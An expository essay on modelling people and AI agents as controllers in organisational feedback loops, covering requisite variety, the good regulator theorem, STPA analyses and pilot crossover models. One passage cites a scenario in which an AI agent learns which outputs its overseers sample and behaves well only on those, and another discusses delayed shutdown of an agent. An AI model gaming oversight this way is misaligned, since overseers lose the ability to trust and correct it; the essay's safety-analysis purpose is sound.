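# Humans and AI agents as controllers in organisational feedback systems

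## Feedback loops in organisations and what can act as a controller

In a feedback loop, someone or something measures a result, compares it with a goal and acts on the difference, which changes the next measurement. Control theory, the branch of engineering and mathematics that studies such loops, is best known for thermostats and autopilots, but organisations have many feedback loops too. A shop reorders stock when the shelves run low, and a finance department freezes hiring when spending passes the budget. In most of these loops, a person compares the result with the goal and chooses what to do. In some, a formula does this, and more recently software built on language models can do it as well. Control theory describes all three with the same mathematics, which raises the question of how much that description leaves out.

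### The parts of a loop

For example, a manager runs a service desk that receives about 100 requests a day, and her ten clerks each clear ten. She likes to have 20 requests waiting at closing time, enough to keep everyone busy the next morning. One Monday, arrivals rise to 110 a day and stay there. She counts the queue each evening, sees it grow, and calls in extra clerks.

The queue is the *controlled process*, the part of the organisation whose behaviour she wants to keep near a goal. Her evening count is the *sensor*, and the figure of 20 is the *reference*. She is the *controller*, because she compares the count with the reference and chooses the correction. The *actuator* is whatever applies the correction to the process, here the roster and the clerks it brings in. The ten additional requests a day are a *disturbance*, an influence that the controller did not choose. The *delay* is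 the time between a change in the queue and her correction taking effect.

Suppose she calls in one extra clerk for every ten requests above 20, and sends one home for every ten below. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which applies this theory to AI agents, gives such a rule as u(t) = K(r(t) − y(t)), where y is the measurement, r the reference and u the correction. K is the *gain*, which is how strongly the controller reacts to a given error. For the desk, K is minus one clerk per ten requests, which is negative because she adds staff when the queue is above the reference. The table shows the evening count under three versions of the rule.

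| Evening | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks come the next day | 20 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Clerks come a day later than that | 20 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| The later arrival, with double the gain | 20 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 100 |

One extra day of delay makes a steady queue swing between 20 and 40 people indefinitely. A manager who reacts more strongly to the swings makes them worse. With the stronger reaction, the desk is empty on the fourth evening and 100 people are waiting on the seventh. The combination of delay and gain (how strongly the manager reacts) causes the swings, so they would occur whoever applied the rule.

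The first row has a flaw as well. The manager keeps her eleventh clerk only while the count stands ten too high, so the queue never returns to 20. A rule that also considered how long the error had lasted would fix that. But no rule that waits for the count can prevent the first bad evening. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) calls this error-controlled regulation and argues that it can only partly succeed, because the disturbance has to show up in the result before anyone reacts. The paper contrasts it with regulation that responds directly to the cause. For example, a cow's skin senses a stream of icy air, and the cow generates heat before its blood cools at all. The manager could do the equivalent by reading tomorrow's bookings.

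An AI agent can take her place in this loop. An AI agent is a software system, today usually built on a language model, that chooses and carries out actions over several steps with tools it has been given. Wang and colleagues describe it as a cycle of perceiving, reasoning, acting and revising. The agent keeps a context, which is the text it has accumulated so far. It chooses an action, such as a call to a scheduling program, adds the result to the context, and uses the enlarged context to choose the next action. Wang and colleagues name writing code, operating computer software and automated research as fields where such agents work. Programmers, office staff and researchers did these tasks before, and in many places still do. At the service desk, an agent would read the queue figures and book the clerks.

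An agent with tools closes the feedback loop only if it uses what the tools return. Wang and colleagues describe a failure they call feedback blindness, in which a language model repeats its earlier plan without taking in the tool's output. The agent receives measurements but ignores them, like a manager who counts the queue every evening and never looks at the counts.

### Why the definition ignores what the controller is made of

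The manager's position in the loop can be described without mentioning her, by its inputs (counts and a target) and its output (roster changes). According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this way of describing things grew out of war work in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived.

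Wiener and Bigelow turned the experience into a short philosophical essay with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) proposed studying any object by its output, meaning the changes it produces in its surroundings, and by how that output relates to its input, meaning the outside events that modify the object. The essay deliberately left out the object's internal structure. It then asked what it means for behaviour to have a purpose. A target-seeking torpedo qualifies, but a clock does not, because although people design it for a purpose, its movement heads towards no final condition. They explained the difference by negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal governs what the object does next. A snake striking at a frog gets no information from the frog once the movement has begun, so they classed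 the strike as behaviour without feedback. By the same test, a manager who fixes the year's roster in January and never looks at the queue is not running a feedback loop.

They also recognised the problem in the table's third row. A machine that follows a moving light and overshoots will correct too hard in the other direction, and its swings will grow until it misses. They compared this with patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands shake more and more as they raise a glass of water to their mouths.

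They concluded that the same analysis of behaviour serves for machines and living organisms, although they wrote that the study of structure reveals deep differences between the two. Whether the methods should always coincide, they wrote, depends on whether one group has some unique quality that the other lacks. No such quality had appeared "so far", which leaves room for new evidence.

Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) named the field, and its subtitle gave the scope as control and communication in the animal and the machine. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) wrote that cybernetics studies what a thing does, not what it is, and that the material is irrelevant. He thought this gave different fields a single vocabulary, so that a discovery about servomechanisms could help someone who studies the brain or society. He added a limit that later borrowers tend to omit, which is that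 one field can suggest laws in another but can't prove them. A result about torpedoes therefore gives someone who runs a service desk only a reason to investigate whether something similar happens there.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Any biological, cyber-physical or social actor that can set goals may have control in this sense. The paper distinguishes the entity that sets a goal from the system it uses to reach that goal. If head office chose the figure of 20, the manager, or the agent that replaces her, controls the queue in the engineer's sense, but head office has control in the paper's sense.

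### The interchangeability assumption

A model of a mixed organisation also assumes that a person and an AI agent with the same input-output behaviour can fill the same controller position without changing the analysis. We call this the interchangeability assumption. Conant and Ashby mention the mathematical idea behind it, the "black box" comparison, which ignores internal states and treats two boxes as identical if equal inputs give equal outputs.

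In the model, the queue responds to arrivals and to the number of clerks on the floor. If two controllers turn every history of counts into the same roster at the same time, every later count will also be the same, and any calculation about the queue will give the same result for both. Where a controller's choices vary from one occasion to the next, as those of people and language models do, the probabilities of those choices have to match.

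The premise is hard to establish. "Every history" includes histories that have not happened yet, and a month of ordinary records shows only that two controllers agree on ordinary days. The diagram may also omit some channels. A manager who walks past the counter hears that a competitor has closed, and clerks may work harder for a manager they like, but an agent that reads the same evening count has neither channel. If an analyst adds the missing channels to the model, the two controllers no longer have the same inputs and outputs, so the assumption does not apply to them. The harder objection is that an organisation may want something from the manager besides her rosters, such as an explanation, which the black-box comparison does not cover.

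### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The best-known result that holds for any controller is a counting argument. Suppose a smaller desk may receive 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 or 60 requests on a given day, and the manager learns the number each morning. She wants capacity to match requests, and with six staffing levels she can achieve this every day. With only two levels, which can handle 10 and 40 requests, she uses the lower one when 10, 20 or 30 requests arrive and the higher one otherwise. She then ends each day 0, 10 or 20 requests short, so her two staffing levels reduce six possible disturbances to three outcomes.

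No other pair of levels does better. One staffing level set against two different demands always gives two different mismatches, and when two levels share six demands, at least one of them must face three. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an explanatory page on the principle, states the general form. If variety V is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable possibilities, then

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − B

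where E stands for the outcomes, D for the disturbances, R for the regulator's responses, and B for the variety that buffering absorbs before the regulator does anything. (The page writes K for this last term.) At the desk, without a buffer, log 6 − log 2 = log 3. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a paper on language models as judges, quotes Ashby's own phrase for it: "variety can destroy variety."

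The buffering term deserves more attention than it usually gets, because slack can substitute for variety in a controller's responses. If only unserved requests count as failures, the manager can staff for 60 every day, and that single response handles all six disturbances. The organisation then has to pay clerks who are idle on quieter days. Under the law, whether a controller needs as many responses as there are disturbances therefore depends on which outcomes matter and how much slack there is.

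A controller also gains nothing from having many responses if it cannot tell situations apart. If the morning forecast reads only "quiet" or "busy", six staffing levels are no more useful than two. Wang and colleagues include this limit in their version for AI agents, which requires the smaller of two quantities, the responses an agent can produce and the internal states it can distinguish, to match the variety of the environment. An agent's *authority*, meaning the permission the organisation gives it, also limits its variety. If it may choose between only two rosters, it has two responses, however capable its language model. Observability (whether the measurements reveal the state of the process) and controllability (whether the available actions can change that state) are separate tests with their own mathematics.

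People now apply the law well beyond cases where counting is possible. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) uses it to argue against relying on a single audit to oversee a fleet of AI agents, since the audit happens once and the agents keep producing new behaviour. The argument seems sensible, and the paper explicitly presents it as an application of the law, not a proof.

### The good regulator theorem

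Conant and Ashby's theorem is much weaker than its title, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." The title has become a slogan, and *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents in companies, repeats it as an established requirement. If the title were literally true, good results from an AI agent would show that the agent contains a model of the business.

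The theorem concerns a system whose events S occur with fixed probabilities, a regulator whose actions R depend probabilistically on S, and a table that assigns an outcome Z to each pair of event and action. A regulator is optimal if it minimises the entropy of Z, a measure of how spread out the outcomes are. The theorem states that the simplest optimal regulator follows a mapping h from S to R, so it always responds to a given event with the same action.

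The first step of the proof is to show that all the actions an optimal regulator uses for a given event lead to the same outcome. If two of them led to different outcomes, shifting a little probability towards whichever outcome was already more common would make the outcomes less spread out, so the regulator would not have been optimal. One can therefore keep a single action for each event and drop the rest without loss, which leaves a mapping from events to actions.

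If overtime and temporary staff leave the queue at exactly the same length on busy days, a manager who tosses a coin between them is optimal, yet her choice is not a function of the state of the desk. The theorem covers her only once she stops choosing at random. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models, and describe all of these as "unnecessarily complex", so the "every" in their title is wrong by their own account.

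"Model" in Conant and Ashby's proof also means only that the action is a function of the event, and that function can be constant. The manager who staffs for 60 every day has a perfect record if judged on unserved requests alone, with a "model" that assigns the same number to every event. The proof measures success by low entropy, so a desk with 500 people waiting every evening scores perfectly, with an entropy of zero. Conant and Ashby knew that an outcome can be steady without meeting the goal, and chose entropy partly because it works where outcomes can be classified but not measured. The regulator in the proof also responds to the state itself. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) lists perfect knowledge of that state among the original assumptions, and no manager or agent has such knowledge.

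Two papers from 2025 try to improve on this. *The Algorithmic Regulator* measures success differently, counting a regulator as good if the shortest computer program that reproduces the record of outcomes is shorter with the regulator in place than without it. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, by Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, redefines "model". It applies more directly to people and AI agents because it allows for a regulator that sees only part of its surroundings.

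Virgo and colleagues start with a regulator and an environment that affect each other step by step, and an observer who decides which of their joint states count as good. They call the regulator good if there is a non-empty set of these good states that the pair never leaves once in it. Each internal state of the regulator can then be matched with the environment states that can accompany it within that set. They prove that an observer can consistently read these matching states as what the regulator "believes" about the environment, and that the beliefs update properly as new sensor readings come in. For example, if an agent's memory holds the note "surge" only while arrivals are at 110, an observer can read the note as a belief that arrivals are high.

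This theorem covers every good regulator, but the model can be trivial. A doorstop that keeps a door open has a model consisting of a single belief that never changes. A detective who eliminates suspects one by one has a rich model. Most regulators fall somewhere in between, and the theorem does not determine where. The model also depends partly on the observer, who chose the boundary, the goal and the interpretation. Conant and Ashby concluded that anyone who designs a regulator should begin by building a model, but Virgo and colleagues decline to draw that conclusion.

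So a month of good queue figures does not show that either an AI agent or the manager has a model of the desk that would still work if the business changed. The manager's model might be a rule of thumb that has never been tested in a bad winter.

### Control, oversight and accountability

Control is choosing corrections that keep a process near its goal. Oversight is watching a controller and being able to correct, restrict or replace it, without making its decisions. Accountability means that someone must explain conduct to a forum that can question, judge and impose consequences.

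Organisations can give control to machines while people set the boundaries and take responsibility for the consequences. *The CASE Framework* cites practitioners who want this division, with machines absorbing variety. However, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) takes up the legal scholar Fink's warning that the human overseer may become a "liability sponge", who absorbs responsibility for failures they could not realistically have prevented.

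## Drawing the loop: the boundary, the goal and the positions people and agents hold

The service desk was easy to draw because it had one manager, one count and one target. In most organisations, several people and programs act on the same work, and the modeller has to choose which to include. In an online shop's refund department, for example, clerks read customers' requests and either pay or refuse them. Each morning an AI agent decides how many requests the department will close that day and shares them out among the clerks. The team leader, who used to make this decision, now watches how the agent makes it. Customers who think a refusal was wrong can complain, and their complaints join the same queue as the refund requests.

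A single loop drawn around the queue, with the agent as controller, would leave out every customer whom a clerk wrongly refused and who has not complained yet, because those customers are no longer in the queue.

### Start with the losses, then choose the boundary

Safety engineers have a procedure, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), that makes such omissions less likely. It is based on an accident model by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, who argued in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* that accident models should cover social and organisational factors and go beyond assigning blame. Her model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats an accident as a failure of control, in which nothing kept the system within safe limits. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to carry out the analysis. According to the handbook, STAMP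 can include software, people and organisations "without having to treat them differently or separately". An analyst therefore asks the same questions about each of them, though the answers may differ.

STPA begins with losses, meaning outcomes that stakeholders find unacceptable. Stakeholders say what they value, and the analyst turns each value into a loss. A loss should not mention a cause such as "human error", because the analysis has not yet established the causes. In the refund department, possible losses include customers losing money that the shop owes them and the shop losing money to false claims. A modeller who started from the department's software would probably have chosen queue length instead, because the software already counts it.

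The analyst then looks for hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. One hazard at the shop is that the department has refused valid claims without knowing which ones. Reversing this hazard gives the constraint that the department must find and correct wrong refusals before the customer gives up.

All of this requires a boundary. The handbook calls a system "an abstraction conceived by the analyst" and recommends including the parts that the designers can influence. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) gives the example of a construction firm that can put up fences on the roof it is repairing but not on the roof next door. The boundary is less obvious for the refund department, because careless packing in the warehouse causes some of the returns. If the model includes the warehouse, better packing is a possible correction.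 Otherwise, the broken goods are a disturbance, and the department can only process refunds faster.

### Who sets the reference

The next choice is the reference and who sets it. Suppose the head of customer service wants about 200 requests waiting each morning. Chin and colleagues would call her the entity, which sets the goal, and the department the system, which achieves it.

The same thing can be both an entity and part of a system. A thermostat is only a system, because someone else picks the temperature. A delivery company is an entity whose goal is to deliver parcels on time and cheaply, and its system includes trucks and drivers. Each driver is also an entity, with goals for driving the route and handing over the parcels, and with a smaller system of a truck and a journey plan. The truck's brakes serve a goal too, but the driver did not design them and can only use them, check them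 and report faults. Chin and colleagues add that the company reaches its goals reliably only if the drivers' goals fit with its own.

They also allow an AI to count as an entity if its behaviour is sufficiently directed at goals, whether or not it is conscious. In practice, a modeller needs to know who can change the reference. If the agent may only choose how many requests to close, the head of customer service still sets the goal. If it may also decide that 300 waiting requests are acceptable in December, it sets part of the goal, and a diagram that shows 200 as a fixed input is wrong. The same applies to a team leader who quietly tolerates 300.

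### Controllers, their actions and their feedback

Once the goal and the boundary are settled, the analyst draws the *control structure*, a diagram of who controls what, usually with the greatest authority at the top. Downward arrows show control actions and upward arrows show feedback. Rismani and colleagues define a controller as an algorithm, a person or an organisation, and a controller can control another controller. In the refund department, the head of customer service gives the agent a target, the agent assigns the clerks their daily work, and the clerks act on the requests. The team leader can restrict the agent or switch it off.

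Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) lists four conditions for controlling a process:

- **Goal:** the controller has something to achieve or maintain.
- **Action:** it can affect the state of the process.
- **Model:** it is or contains a model of the process.
- **Observability:** it can find out the state of the process.

The third condition resembles Conant and Ashby's slogan, but their theorem is weaker than the slogan. Leveson's reason for the condition is more practical. A controller has to know the state of the process and estimate the effect of each action, and many accidents have happened because a controller got this wrong. The same diagram describes the mistake whether the controller is a program or a person. The software of the Mars Polar Lander mistook sensor noise for a landing and shut down the descent engines while the spacecraft was still in the air. The captain of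 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the mooring because he thought the car deck doors were shut.

In STAMP, this picture is the controller's *process model*. Thomas (2018) lists its contents in his teaching slides as the current state, the ways the process can change state, and the relationships that must hold among its variables. Feedback keeps the model up to date. The agent at the shop might have a process model in which a closed request is finished. It would count the queue correctly every morning but fail to expect the refused customers who are going to come back.

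People who lack feedback often look careless. The handbook describes a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose pedals kept breaking, although identical pedals in the real aircraft did not. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly as it comes to a stop. The simulator did not show this, so the pilots braked longer and harder than necessary. Showing the pilots the dip was a better solution than training them or buying stronger pedals.

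Once the structure is complete, the analyst goes through each control action and asks when it would be unsafe. A controller may fail to act, act when it should not, act at the wrong time, or stop too late or too soon. Finally, the analyst works out why each of these might happen. For example, the agent might keep closures high for too long because its feedback shows only the queue.

### An STPA analysis of a welfare office

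De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, applied STPA in an unnamed Dutch city. Caseworkers there use a program called Avola when deciding whether someone is eligible for welfare benefits, but they make the final decision. Avola applies rules that people have written from the law. It is much simpler than an agent built on a language model, but such an agent could hold the same position.

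The researchers drew a first map of Avola and its surroundings, mainly from the city's public register describing its algorithms, and asked people who knew the subject to correct it. The eight participants were four municipal employees, two staff from the municipal ombudsman and two people from civil society organisations. Six of them attended the mapping workshops, where each marked up a large printed map alone before discussing it with others.

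They added different things depending on where they worked. The civil society staff added routes for complaints, such as the data protection authority and the civil courts. The municipal staff added the politicians who commission the program and approve or reject it. The ombudsman's staff added little, and one of them said that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map. The researchers combined all six maps for the analysis.

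One loss they identified is that an eligible person is denied benefits. In their scenario, Avola receives out-of-date records and recommends a refusal. The caseworker trusts the program because it "implements the law", and approves the recommendation. One participant pointed out that the register doesn't describe the conditions under which caseworkers decide. They may be short of time, and may have to justify in writing any departure from Avola's recommendations.

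The person can then complain. According to an interview with the municipality, the complaint goes to the caseworker responsible for the case, who may well correct the error. But the city's impact assessment stated that nobody tracked error metrics, and described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". If nobody counts the complaints either, nobody will notice if twenty of them have the same cause, and nobody will ask the company that built Avola to change the rule. The office would then have a loop that corrects individual decisions but no sensor in the loop that should correct the program, a gap that the register alone would not have shown.

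These scenarios describe what could happen, and the researchers found no evidence in the impact assessment that Avola had violated anyone's rights. They did not speak to Avola's developers, who may test it rigorously. The eight participants who helped draw the map included no caseworkers or applicants, the two roles at the centre of the first scenario. The gap in the feedback is the best-supported finding because it is based on what the city wrote about its own program.

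A second analysis, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), models a company that uses an AI agent to write its own software. The company is based on public documents from AI developers and does not represent any particular firm. The control structure has three controllers: an oversight team, a software engineer and the agent. The engineer directs the agent, and the oversight team can restrict both, so the engineer and the agent are controlled processes as well as controllers.

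In one of their scenarios, the oversight team sees that it must shut the agent down but does so too late. The warning may have been waiting in a queue, or the company's procedure for approving a shutdown may have taken too long. The team has a goal, an action, a model and feedback, but it fails because of delay. With a related method, Carlucci and colleagues also searched the published safety frameworks for missing controllers. They found four control actions that the documents assign to nobody, including the authority to pause or restrict the agent's use. The companies may have given someone these jobs without saying so in public. Such gaps are easier to spot in a diagram than in a long policy document, because each one appears as an arrow that starts from no box.

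Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts working from the same sources would plausibly draw different structures and find different hazards, and the Dutch workshops support this. A control structure is therefore an analyst's interpretation of how an organisation works, so it matters who drew it.

### People and agents in every position

The same person or agent can hold different positions in different loops. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to watch chat groups for bomb threats. In a loop meant to prevent bombings, the agent is a sensor, because it flags conversations for a human officer. Barrett and colleagues draw a different loop, in which the agency controls how well the flagging works. In that loop, the agent and the officer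 are both part of the controlled process. The sensor is a person who samples the agent's output, and the actuator is another person who adjusts the agent's instructions.

Real medical systems vary in the same way. Rismani and colleagues examined two that were under development. The one in the Netherlands is a sensor because it estimates whether a premature baby is developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and warns the clinicians, who decide what to do. The one in Canada is a controller because it chooses insulin doses for people with diabetes without human approval.

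All four positions exist in the refund department, and either kind of worker could fill them.

| Position | A person | An AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The team leader decides how many requests to close | The agent decides how many requests to close |
| Sensor | A clerk re-reads a sample of refusals | An agent re-reads refusals and reports the doubtful ones |
| Actuator | A clerk pays or refuses | An agent pays or refuses |
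| Controlled process | Clerks whose pace the agent sets | An agent whose daily closures the team leader limits |

The last row includes software that manages people, which people tend to find uncomfortable. When software assigns jobs to couriers, tracks their location and gives fewer jobs to the slow ones, the software is the controller and the couriers' work is the controlled process. The clerks at the shop are in a similar position. The mathematics would be the same if a human manager did the software's job, but European law places special duties on companies that manage people with software.

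People respond to control differently from a stock of goods, and this matters for the model. The clerks can see that the agent counts closures, so a clerk who wants to look fast can refuse the complicated requests, which takes a minute, instead of investigating them, which takes twenty. *Engineering a Safer World* reports a similar finding by the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen in nuclear power plants, where people adapted to local improvements in unpredicted ways that cancelled them out. A modeller who puts people in the controlled process therefore has to include what they know about the controller and what they want for themselves. An AI agent in the controlled process may also adapt to measurement. In one of Barrett and colleagues' scenarios, the agent works out which of its outputs the agency will sample and behaves well only on those.

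### Beer's alternative: functions an organisation needs to survive

STPA draws an organisation as a ladder of authority and looks for ways in which it could cause a loss. The British management theorist Stafford Beer drew it differently. His Viable System Model, which he set out in *Brain of the Firm* (1972) and later books, asks which functions an organisation needs if it is to survive in a changing environment. He named five and numbered them:

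1. Operations do the work. In the refund department, these might be the groups that deal with clothing and with electronics.
2. Coordination stops the operating units from disturbing one another, for instance through a shared rota.
3. Control manages the units as a whole and divides resources among them. Beer added an audit channel through which it can occasionally inspect the work directly.
4. Intelligence watches the outside world and the future, such as a new consumer law or a new kind of fraud.
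5. Policy decides what the organisation is for, and settles conflicts between the needs of the present and those of the future.

These are functions, so one person may perform several, and the members of a committee may share one. An AI agent could, in principle, perform any of them. Beer's model is also recursive, so each operating unit should contain all five functions. The refund department is one operating unit of the shop, and the clothing group is one operating unit of the department.

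The model is useful for finding jobs that nobody does. An analyst who applies STPA to the refund department, with wrong refusals as the loss, might never ask who is watching for changes in consumer law. The analyst would ask this when checking who performs Beer's fourth function. Carlucci and colleagues found the same kind of gap in the published frameworks, which describe the controls that restrict the agent but not who writes and revises the policies behind them.

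Beer's model is less specific about failure than STPA. It shows that the department needs an audit channel, but an analyst needs a method like STPA to ask what happens when the audit comes a month late. Neither diagram yields numbers. To get them, the modeller needs equations based on quantities that someone can measure.

### When the organisation has no standard to measure against

Many organisations lack such quantities, and the management scholar Geert Hofstede saw this as a reason to reject the approach for much of their work. In *The Poverty of Management Control Philosophy* (1978), he argued that the feedback model of management assumes that a standard exists, that managers can measure what the organisation has accomplished, and that they can use the difference between the two to correct the work. These assumptions hold reasonably well for routine, industrial work. Elsewhere, objectives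 may be vague or disputed, and people settle them by negotiation. Hofstede recommended a political model for such work, and thought that forcing it into a feedback loop, for instance through management by objectives, was bound to fail.

William Ouchi, in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (1979), asked whether an organisation can measure the output of any given piece of work and whether it knows the transformation process, meaning how its workers' actions turn into results.

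| | Knows how the work produces results | Does not know |
|---|---|---|
| **Can measure the output** | Supervise behaviour or measure output | Measure output |
| **Cannot measure the output** | Supervise behaviour | Rely on shared values |

Ouchi's example for the bottom right was a research laboratory. Nobody can specify the steps that lead to a discovery, and its value may take years to appear. Such an organisation selects people carefully, trains them for a long time, and relies on them to want the right things. He called this clan control. It has no error signal in the ordinary sense, and it is unclear what would replace the long training if an AI agent did the research.

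A closure is a good output for the refund department only if the decision was right. The department seems to belong in the top row because it counts its closures every day, but the count does not show whether the decisions were right. The Dutch welfare office had the same difficulty. It described its error rate as marginal but had not measured it. So Hofstede's objection applies even to routine work whenever what is easy to measure is not what matters.

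Chin and colleagues argue that an entity can be in control even when its goals are qualitative or vague. A mathematician may set out to prove a theorem without knowing which one, and a research department can reliably make progress even though judging progress is partly subjective. They would count the laboratory as in control if it keeps producing good research, but this does not supply a number to subtract from the reference, so the laboratory's gain still cannot be calculated.

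STPA is better suited to work that has clear failures but no measure of success. It relies on constraints, and people can often agree that a case violates a constraint even if they cannot measure how well the organisation is doing. An ombudsman can establish that the city wrongly refused one applicant without a theory of good welfare administration. The modeller can then draw the loop and look for missing feedback without writing equations.

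A modeller can also add the missing measurement. If a second clerk re-examined 50 refusals a week, the shop could estimate how many were wrong. But sampling cannot settle a disagreement about the goal itself, and Hofstede is right that the parties then have to negotiate. For example, the head of customer service may want short queues while the finance director wants fewer refunds. A modeller who uses one of these goals as the diagram's only reference takes that person's side and hides the disagreement.

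### The refund department in two equations

Suppose the managers have agreed to keep the backlog and the number of undiscovered wrong refusals at their normal levels. On an ordinary day, the shop might receive 90 new requests and 10 complaints, and the clerks might close 100 cases, so the backlog stays the same. One closure in ten is a wrong refusal, which adds 10 customers to the 50 who have been wrongly refused but have not yet complained. A fifth of those 50, or 10, complain that day, so the number of undiscovered wrong refusals also stays the same.

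The model describes departures from this ordinary day. Let x1 be the backlog minus its normal level of 200, let x2 be the number of undiscovered wrong refusals minus 50, and let u be the number of closures minus 100. If new requests continue to arrive at 90 a day, then

x1(t+1) = x1(t) + a·x2(t) − u(t)

x2(t+1) = (1−a)·x2(t) + b·u(t)

where t counts the days, a = 0.2 is the share of wrongly refused customers who complain each day, and b = 0.1 is the number of wrong refusals per extra closure. In the first equation, complaints add to the backlog and extra closures reduce it. In the second, the customers who have not complained stay in the undiscovered group, and extra closures add new ones. Together x1 and x2 are the state, since anyone who knows both, and knows what u will be from now on, can calculate every later day.

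After a sale, the backlog is 50 cases above normal. The agent has the clerks close 150 cases in one day, so u is 50, and then has them return to 100 a day.

| Morning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Much later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backlog above normal (x1) | 50 | 0 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 5 |
| Undiscovered wrong refusals above normal (x2) | 0 | 5 | 4 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 0 |

On the first morning after the rush, the backlog is at its target. The shop also owes money to five more customers than usual, but nobody there knows it. As these customers complain over the following weeks, the backlog rises again by five. Adding the two equations shows why. The complaints cancel out, because each one only moves a customer from one group to the other, and the total x1 + x2 falls by (1 − b)·u. Each extra closure therefore permanently removes only 0.9 of a case from the department.

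Observability concerns whether the agent or the team leader could work out x2 from the daily backlog, and controllability concerns what either could achieve by choosing u.

The equations simplify a good deal. They treat the shares as exact, though the real numbers would vary from day to day. They assume that every wrongly refused customer eventually complains, but many would give up, and the shop would keep their money without seeing an error. They also keep b at 0.1 however hard the clerks have to work. If rushed clerks make more mistakes, b rises with u and the department is no longer a linear system, the kind covered by the standard tests of observability and controllability.

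## Describing a person and an AI agent in the same terms

The two equations for the refund department describe how the backlog responds to u, the number of extra closures, but not how anyone chooses u. To predict what the department will do, the modeller also needs an equation for the controller. A controller that is a formula already provides this equation, but if the controller is a person, someone has to find the equation by experiment. The engineers who first did this studied people who aimed guns and flew aircraft.

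### A pilot as a block in the diagram

*Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (McRuer and Krendel, 1974) quotes two researchers from before the Second World War, Crowley and Skan, who thought that pilots' adaptability made it almost impossible to describe their control mathematically. A pilot might control one machine by a certain law but would change methods for the next. During the war, the electrical engineer Arnold Tustin measured how gunners steered a power-driven gun. He divided their movements into a part that a linear equation could predict from the error and a leftover part, the *remnant*.

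McRuer and Krendel describe a simple task that shows how people adapt. A flight instructor watches a screen that displays only the error, the distance between a target and a point that the instructor controls with a small stick. The target moves unpredictably, and the instructor tries to keep the error at zero. The experimenters then change what the stick does.

| What the stick controls | How the person moves the stick | Delay (seconds) |
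|---|---|---|
| The point's speed | In proportion to the error | 0.14 |
| The point's speed, but the point also runs away by itself | In proportion to the error | 0.07 |
| The point's acceleration | In proportion to how fast the error is changing | 0.43 |
| The point's position | In proportion to the error added up over time | 0.18 |

(The last row comes from a different person, who was not a pilot and had little training.)

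Crowley and Skan were right that the person's rule changes with the machine. But the person and the machine *together* behave in nearly the same way each time. A stick that controls speed makes the machine add up the person's movements over time. A stick that controls acceleration makes it add them up twice, and the person compensates by reacting to the rate of change. A stick that controls position leaves out the adding up, so the person does it instead. The combination always adds up the error once, after a delay. McRuer and Krendel call this the *crossover model*:

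Yp(jω)·Yc(jω) = ωc·e^(−jωτ)/(jω)

Yp is the person and Yc is the machine, the controlled process. The formula gives their combined response to an error that varies as a regular wave of frequency ω, in radians per second (a full cycle is about 6.28 radians). Dividing by jω represents adding up the error over time, which shrinks fast waves more than slow ones and delays every wave by a quarter of a cycle. The term e^(−jωτ) adds a further delay of τ seconds. At the *crossover frequency* ωc, the response is as large as the error. A person who reacts more strongly has a higher ωc.

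### What the phase margin means

Suppose the crossover frequency ωc is 3 radians per second and the delay τ is 0.3 seconds. The delay shifts a wave at that frequency by 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 radians, or about 52 degrees. Integration adds another 90 degrees, so the response lags by about 142 degrees.

If the response were 180 degrees late, or half a cycle, a push to the left meant for a point that was too far right would arrive when the point was already too far left. Since the response at this frequency is as large as the error, the swing would repeat forever. The pair is 38 degrees short of that delay, and this difference is its *phase margin*, which in radians is π/2 − ωcτ.

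The margin is how much the delay or the strength of the reaction can increase before the loop fails. At 3 radians per second, a margin of 38 degrees means the pair could tolerate about 0.22 seconds of additional delay. With the delay unchanged, the person could react about 75% more strongly before the loop failed. The service desk manager had a margin of zero once the clerks came a day later, and the queue swung between 20 and 40 indefinitely.

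The crossover model also predicts accuracy. If the target's movements contain only frequencies up to ωi, and ωi is well below ωc, the mean squared error is about (1/3)(ωi/ωc)² times the mean square of the target's movement. If ωi is 1 and ωc is 3, that multiplier is 1/27, so the typical error is about a fifth of the target's typical movement. According to McRuer and Krendel, practice raises ωc until it levels off, so engineers can use ωc to measure the effect of training.

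*Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (2019) notes that the model applies only to frequencies near the crossover frequency. *Human Operator Modeling and Lie-Derivative Based Control* (2009) adds that models of this kind represent the operator's control behaviour and leave out the operator's physiological and psychological structure. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow proposed this approach in 1943, and the model makes it quantitative.

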